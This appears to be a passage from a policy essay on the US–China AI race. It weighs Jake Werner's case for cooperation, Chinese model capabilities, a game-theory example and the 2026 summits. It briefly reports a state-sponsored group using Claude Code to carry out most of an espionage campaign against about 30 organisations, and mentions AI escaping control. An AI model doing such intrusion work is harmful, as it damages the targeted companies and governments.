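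It is less clear whether China chose this path or had to take it. The policy journal American Affairs suggests that the Chinese state sincerely, and possibly correctly, believes the benefits of AI will come from applications and wide use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that both Beijing's priorities and the constraints on Chinese companies push them toward other kinds of progress. Computing power is the obvious constraint. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, the United States would hold "the decisive advantage". China's government would therefore have reason to emphasize factories and robots even if it badly wanted AGI. Its priorities might change if chips became plentiful, so they are only moderate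 evidence of its long-term goals.

Several Chinese companies do want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that Alibaba was working toward artificial superintelligence. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, notes that practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI mentions Beijing's plan to lead the world by 2030, and describes brutal competition among the country's AI firms. This supports Werner's objection to treating China as a monolith, though it is not very reassuring, since fierce competition tends to produce better products. The Party can also pressure companies to do what it wants, and Werner himself criticizes it for using heavy-handed tactics to push business onto the national security agenda.

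Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that China's military already uses AI to increase combat power. According to The Washington Times (2026), he said Chinese commanders valued it for finding targets in large amounts of sensor data and working out an adversary's intentions. Paparo has to plan for a war with China, so he has reason to stress such dangers, but the uses he described are ordinary, and the American military pursues them too.

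China's AI policy is consistent with both Werner's view and Doshi's. A government that wanted only prosperity and security would spread AI through its factories, make its own chips and give its army better targeting, and one that wanted to displace the United States would start with the same steps.

### How good the models are and who uses them

People arguing about the AI race often conflate China's intentions, the abilities of its models and the number of people who use them. A model may be popular because it is cheap, and a government can do harm with a model that is well behind the best.

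In late 2026 the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese ones trail them by months. In the spring of 2026 the Asia Society estimated that Chinese developers took two to three months to match American releases, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 14 months. Kynge's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), written in August for the London think tank Chatham House, also described Chinese models as catching up. In July, Dodge and Hochberg said China was still behind in both the large general-purpose models that other products run on and the hardware for them.

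The gap varies by type of AI. According to Brookings, the United States leads in large models that carry out tasks as agents, while China leads in physical AI, including robots. The Asia Society says two Chinese video generators, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, significantly outperform OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo.

A gap of two or three months probably understates the American lead, because it covers only released models. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg, who recount this, say Anthropic first gave access to a privileged group of defenders. (They say that Claude, Anthropic's own model, largely wrote their account of recent AI developments.) They also maintain that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its models on the outputs of Western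 ones. This method, known as distillation, lets a company catch up cheaply with a stronger model but is much less useful for overtaking it. How much a lead of a few months matters depends on whether the belief in a fast takeoff is right.

Use of Chinese models has grown even faster than their quality. Their share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. The second figure is probably too high worldwide. It closely resembles data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many competing models, and even there the Chinese share approached 30 per cent only in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often care about price, which favours cheap Chinese models. The Asia Society reported that four of the six most-used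 models on the service in April 2026 were Chinese. CNAS also counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Few programs of any kind spread so widely, though the number of users is much smaller because one developer may download a model many times.

Most of this spread comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi urged his audience to encourage open source and called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. CNAS (2026) expects these aims to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. If so, China could become more capable while its best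 models spread more slowly.

### Red Lines and the danger of Chinese AI in absolute terms

Daniel Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), also from CNAS, accepts part of the case against the race framing. Remler argues that policymakers can respond effectively only if they stop thinking about China's AI relative to America's. But CNAS's summary calls the threat from Chinese AI "significant and growing", whatever advantage the United States has.

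Suppose that a model good enough to help with serious cyberattacks exists, and that the best American model is a year ahead of it. The American lead does not protect a hospital whose computers attackers can break into with the weaker model. The danger depends on whether a model is capable enough to do serious harm, and a country in second place can still build one that is.

CNAS describes two routes to harm: direct use by the Chinese state, and the worldwide spread of Chinese models through open-weight releases, smaller versions and low prices. The report says that "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", foreign companies that build on these models may come to depend on them, take on their security flaws and Party ideology, and give Chinese intelligence more ways in.

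The first route is real, but it doesn't always involve Chinese AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on about 30 companies and government bodies. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work on its own, and roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. Werner could not dismiss this as securitized thinking, because the group carried out the campaign. But Claude Code is American, so holding back Chinese models would not have prevented it.

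The second route is a greater problem for Werner because it hardly depends on what Beijing wants. Even if his alternative list of motives is entirely right, a popular Chinese model could still contain a flaw that criminals exploit. Researchers can look for such flaws without guessing at anyone's intentions, which makes this a better argument than RAND's list of forest purchases.

The claim about dependence is less convincing. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, so China's leverage comes mainly from future versions and from models that Chinese companies host themselves. That leverage would grow if Fedasiuk is right that the best models will stop being released openly. It would also resemble what David Sacks wanted for the United States when he defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Chip controls are a poor remedy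 for dependence on models that people can already download. A better remedy would be to offer a cheap American model that developers prefer, which would be competition in Werner's sense.

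## Shared risk: whether racing makes AI more dangerous and cooperation is possible

Being ahead in AI does not protect a country from its rival's mistakes if a second-best model can still do serious harm. In QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a repost of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Knight and Singer point out that someone in Dalian, Dallas or Delhi could use AI to engineer a dangerous pathogen. They conclude that neither country benefits from a race in which a model from either side could cause a catastrophe. Werner also wants the two countries to cooperate on AI, though he has said little about why.

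### What Werner has said about AI risk

Werner's only known statement on the subject is the April 2025 interview with the Chinese state-run *China Daily*, given while he was in Beijing for a dialogue between the Carter Center and a Chinese research academy. Dang quotes only one sentence from him about AI, which calls it "very important" that the two leading countries work together on its potential problems. In Dang's paraphrase, Werner also wanted a global framework to reduce threats to humanity and to employment, and thought the United States should give the Chinese people more room to grow richer through technology.

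A state newspaper has an obvious interest in an American who says such things, and the article contains none of the criticism of Beijing found in his other work. But the views are mild and fit what he writes elsewhere, especially the concern for jobs, so there is little reason to doubt that he holds them. The article doesn't explain which threats to humanity he had in mind or connect them to the race, and he doesn't claim in any known text that racing leads companies or governments to cut corners on safety.

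Werner did not bring up AI at a panel on 11 May 2026, before Trump's trip to Beijing, but spoke about shared interests in economic stability, pandemics and climate change. According to the transcript, the Quincy Institute's *Trump Returns to Beijing* (2026), the moderator put the question about the AI race to Werner's colleague Denis Simon, a specialist in science policy. Simon thought the idea of a race was probably mistaken. He said that AI, unlike a marathon, has no agreed endpoint, that its measures of success keep changing, and that more than two countries are taking part. He saw little chance that the United States and China would develop AI together, but thought they could agree on how to manage its use, beginning with military applications. Some Chinese contacts had told him that it might take a small problem to bring the two sides together.

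### Common good diplomacy and its extension to AI

Werner's general proposal for cooperation is in the Quincy Institute's Brief 46. It has four principles.

1. *Inclusion for all.* Talks on reforming the international order should include at least the G20 countries and the African Union, instead of only American allies.
2. *Affirm and engage China's constructive ideas.* Washington should praise and build on Chinese proposals that ease zero-sum pressures.
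3. *Avoid polemics.* It should criticize the results of Chinese policy without attacking the leaders' motives.
4. *Negotiation, not confrontation.* Where China does harm, the United States should press it through talks that offer both sides something.

The Quincy Institute's *Remedying U.S.–China Relations*, a one-page summary, lists four areas for cooperation: development in poorer countries, climate change, the rules of trade, and international institutions. Werner considers climate the most urgent. He cites as precedents the Paris climate agreement, the 2014 response to Ebola in West Africa, and a science agreement the two countries signed in 1979.

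The main text of Brief 46 never mentions AI, so applying its principles to AI is an inference. The principle of inclusion would favour AI talks in a forum like the G20 over rules that rich democracies write among themselves. Engaging China's ideas would mean taking up the parts of its 2023 and 2025 AI governance proposals that might reduce accidents. Under the rule against polemics, Washington could protest a particular hacking campaign without treating every Chinese AI company as an arm of the state.

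But AI is a harder case than climate change, because governments want many of its dangerous uses for themselves, whereas few want more carbon dioxide for its own sake. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* gives the examples of finding unknown software flaws to attack and recruiting spies. The common good is clearer when the danger is losing control of an AI system, which is why Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, in *Ahead of Beijing*, chose that danger as the common cause for the May summit.

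### From a decisive prize to a more dangerous technology

According to the argument that racing raises the risk, a government that believes the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage will want speed, because it would see coming second as a disaster. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says the usual reasoning is that China won't slow down if the United States does, so the United States must run as fast as possible. He calls this "complete BS".

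Speed leaves less time for testing and makes armed forces less willing to wait for a human decision. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence scholar quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), warns that "unrestrained competition" could worsen the dangers and says safety should not be an afterthought. A guest on Luisa Rodriguez's podcast argues that competition might force militaries to hand control to machines, and expects adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare. But he rejects the term "arms race" because AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

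Grace Werner (not Jake Werner) argued in *Palladium* in 2024 that an us-versus-them framing gives China an incentive to join a risky arms race. Each side reads the other's efforts as proof of hostility, and safety agreements become harder to reach.

Jake Werner makes only the last part of this argument, about the matching response and the loss of trust, and he makes it about exclusion in general. The points about the decisive prize, the pressure for speed, the neglected testing and the military use of AI come from other people.

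The claim that speed leads to less testing matters most and is the hardest to prove. A government in a hurry can hire more researchers and buy more chips without testing less, and American AI companies would race each other even if China had no AI industry. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, treats it as an open question whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI.

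Belief in a decisive prize could also be dangerous even if neither country cuts corners. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, China might in an extreme case launch a pre-emptive military strike if it expected the United States to gain decisive power from AI soon. On this view, the enormous prize that is used to justify racing also gives the losing country a reason to attack. The essay adds that a race can leave both countries worse off even if one ends up stronger.

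### A two-player example

A simple example shows how much the prospects for cooperation depend on the size of the prize. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Werner or his critics. Each government chooses between racing and caution, which means testing models thoroughly before using them. The American payoff comes first in each cell, and T is what a country gets if it races while the other is cautious.

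| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **United States races** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose T is 4. If its rival is cautious, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both were cautious.

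Now suppose T is 2. A government that expects its rival to be cautious does best to be cautious too, since 3 is more than 2. Mutual caution is therefore stable, but so is mutual racing, because a government that is cautious alone still gets nothing. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these numbers, caution is the better choice if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to be cautious. If T is 2.5, that threshold rises to about 67 per cent.

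Securitized thinking could do serious damage in the second case. A government that reads every move as hostile will expect its rival to race, and will race too, even though it would prefer that neither did. Better diplomacy could change that expectation. If T is 4, greater trust makes no difference, and diplomacy would have to change the payoffs.

The payoff for racing alone also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If winning is worth 4 but rushing creates a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing, racing alone is worth 2 on average. Someone can therefore believe that AI will be immensely powerful and still favour caution. The dispute is about both how large the benefits of winning would be and whether the winner would be able to enjoy them.

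Governments also make this choice more than once. Even if T is 4, a country that breaks a truce gains one point in that round but loses two in every later round if its rival races in response. The threat of those losses can sustain a truce if each side can see what the other is doing. On Sinica Podcast's *But China!*, the writer Robert Wright contrasted the arms race between cheetahs and gazelles with one in which the rivals can talk to each other. A decisive strategic advantage would leave no later rounds, so people who think one is possible have less reason to trust a truce.

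In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. A country level with its rival cannot count on winning, they reason, and the balance of power survives if both obtain transformative AI at about the same time. The argument is less persuasive to a country that thinks it is well ahead, and the United States has a large lead in computing power.

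### Lobbying and the companies that slowed down

Transformer's history of the race shows that companies have used China as an argument against safety rules. Taipei Times (2024) reports on an open letter in which AI entrepreneurs and researchers called California's SB 1047 "catastrophic" for innovation and warned that it would help China take the lead. This is good evidence that the race framing makes safety laws harder to pass, but it doesn't show that any company tested a model less because of China.

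Two American companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026 despite the rivalry with China. In September, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. In November, Dario Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He did so even though, according to Fortune (2026), he has stoked the narrative of an arms race with China.

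It is hard to argue after this that no company can be cautious while China is close behind. But the delays were short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Nobody knows how long either company would have waited without competitors, so racing may still reduce caution even though it doesn't eliminate it.

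### The case against cooperation

The critics in this part of the debate respond to the general case for cooperation and do not name Werner. Dodge and Hochberg call AI arms control "a disastrous mistake" and base their argument on AI's potential to amplify a state's power. If they are right about that potential, a country that limits its own AI gives up more than it would by limiting one kind of weapon.

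A lead can also help with safety, since the leading country can use some of it to make time for testing. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* concedes that the dangers call for more human collaboration, but denies that China is a "responsible co-pilot" and argues that the dangers can be averted only if the United States leads. However, a lead helps only if the leader is willing to use it up, and fear of losing the race discourages that. A lead also does nothing about accidents in China. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* proposes competing while working with Beijing on shared dangers, because China will develop advanced AI even if it stays behind. This seems better than only racing or relying on trust, and it does not require the United States to give up its lead first.

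Verification is a more serious problem. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) compares the contest to the nuclear arms race, but there is no way to verify AI activity that is as simple as counting missiles. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. Even the number of chips is uncertain. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia was roughly four times the low end. A treaty that limited training would need inspectors inside the buildings or some technical way to check the work from outside.

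Other agreements need much less checking. In late 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that only a human should be able to launch a nuclear strike. Neither country can easily inspect the other's launch systems, but neither has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. The same reasoning applies to an agreement to warn each other if an AI system escapes control. Such agreements are easy to keep because they require little of either country, but they would not slow a race.

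Critics can also point to China's diplomatic record. Brief 46 acknowledges that Beijing cut off negotiations after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and a channel for AI emergencies would be little use if either side closed it in a crisis. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the spread of Beijing's approach to AI governance would help Chinese companies export their models and would raise American companies' costs. Kynge likewise writes that China wants to set the rules for AI.

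MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an institute worried about superintelligence, collects official statements in reply to sceptics. In one, from July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". Such statements are easy to make, as Werner says of Xi's earlier offers to cooperate, and he relies more on past joint work. Washington's record is not much better. The Biden administration renewed the 1979 science agreement in December 2024, with new protections for data and intellectual property, but Simon told the panel that it was now more or less dormant. Werner would also say that Chinese proposals can serve Chinese interests and still be useful. That is true, but someone has to decide which parts are useful, and Wong and Fedasiuk's warning is relevant to that decision.

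The two governments may fear different things. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an essay by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, that puts threats to social stability first, including deepfakes and influence operations, and cyber threats second. The essay doesn't mention human extinction. The two countries could plausibly work together to prevent cyberattacks, since both depend on vulnerable software. Cooperation against "influence operations" is less plausible because Beijing might apply the term to political criticism that Americans consider legitimate.

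The Quincy Institute's *Is U.S.–China Conflict Inevitable?* announced a debate between Werner and Michael Beckley of the American Enterprise Institute on U.S.–China relations as a whole, not AI specifically. Both rejected the view that a recent flurry of diplomatic contacts was a significant step toward stabilizing relations, but they drew very different conclusions about American policy.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

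Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called their May summit in Beijing "almost unfruitful" on science and technology, although the governments announced new channels for dialogue. Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more to bring the two governments together. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the model's ability to find security flaws "spooked" American officials into opening talks on guardrails. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the two sides had held such talks while Trump publicly rejected the idea.

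Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September brought the first concrete results. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) still described the summit as "short on breakthroughs". It contrasted Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said AI must develop under human control.

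When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief news-aggregator item that doesn't describe the guardrails. They remained far apart on anything broader (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That covers far more than the 2024 commitment on nuclear launches, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan that a machine then carries out.

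Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new curbs to test the détente. The Atlantic Council lists one more meeting for the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

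These results support Werner's belief that Beijing is willing to make agreements. They count somewhat against his view that exclusion ruins cooperation, because the two governments agreed on an incident channel and a military principle while the chip controls stayed in place. But none of the agreements limits what either country may build, so they don't yet show whether cooperation can survive exclusion when cooperating requires either country to give something up.

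Werner sets a much higher standard in his essay in *The Nation* after the Beijing summit. He calls the results "paltry" but thinks the leaders' agreement to seek stability may have been enough, given how close the trade war had come to a complete break. He rejects both confrontation with China, which he blames on the national security establishment, and a peace among billionaires, which he sees in Trump's delegation of executives, including Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He thinks the old peace between business elites enriched the well connected, weakened workers in both countries and helped cause the backlash against China.

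Werner wants the two countries to raise labour standards around the world, provide more public goods, act on climate change and direct investment to places that have missed out on growth. He argues that a larger and fairer world economy would stop commercial rivalry from feeling like a struggle for survival. The essay does not mention AI, but it suggests that he would be wary of an AI deal that mainly suited technology companies. Its main weakness as a guide to AI is that raising labour standards worldwide would take decades. If AGI is only a few years away, the two governments will need agreements on AI long before they have reformed the world economy.
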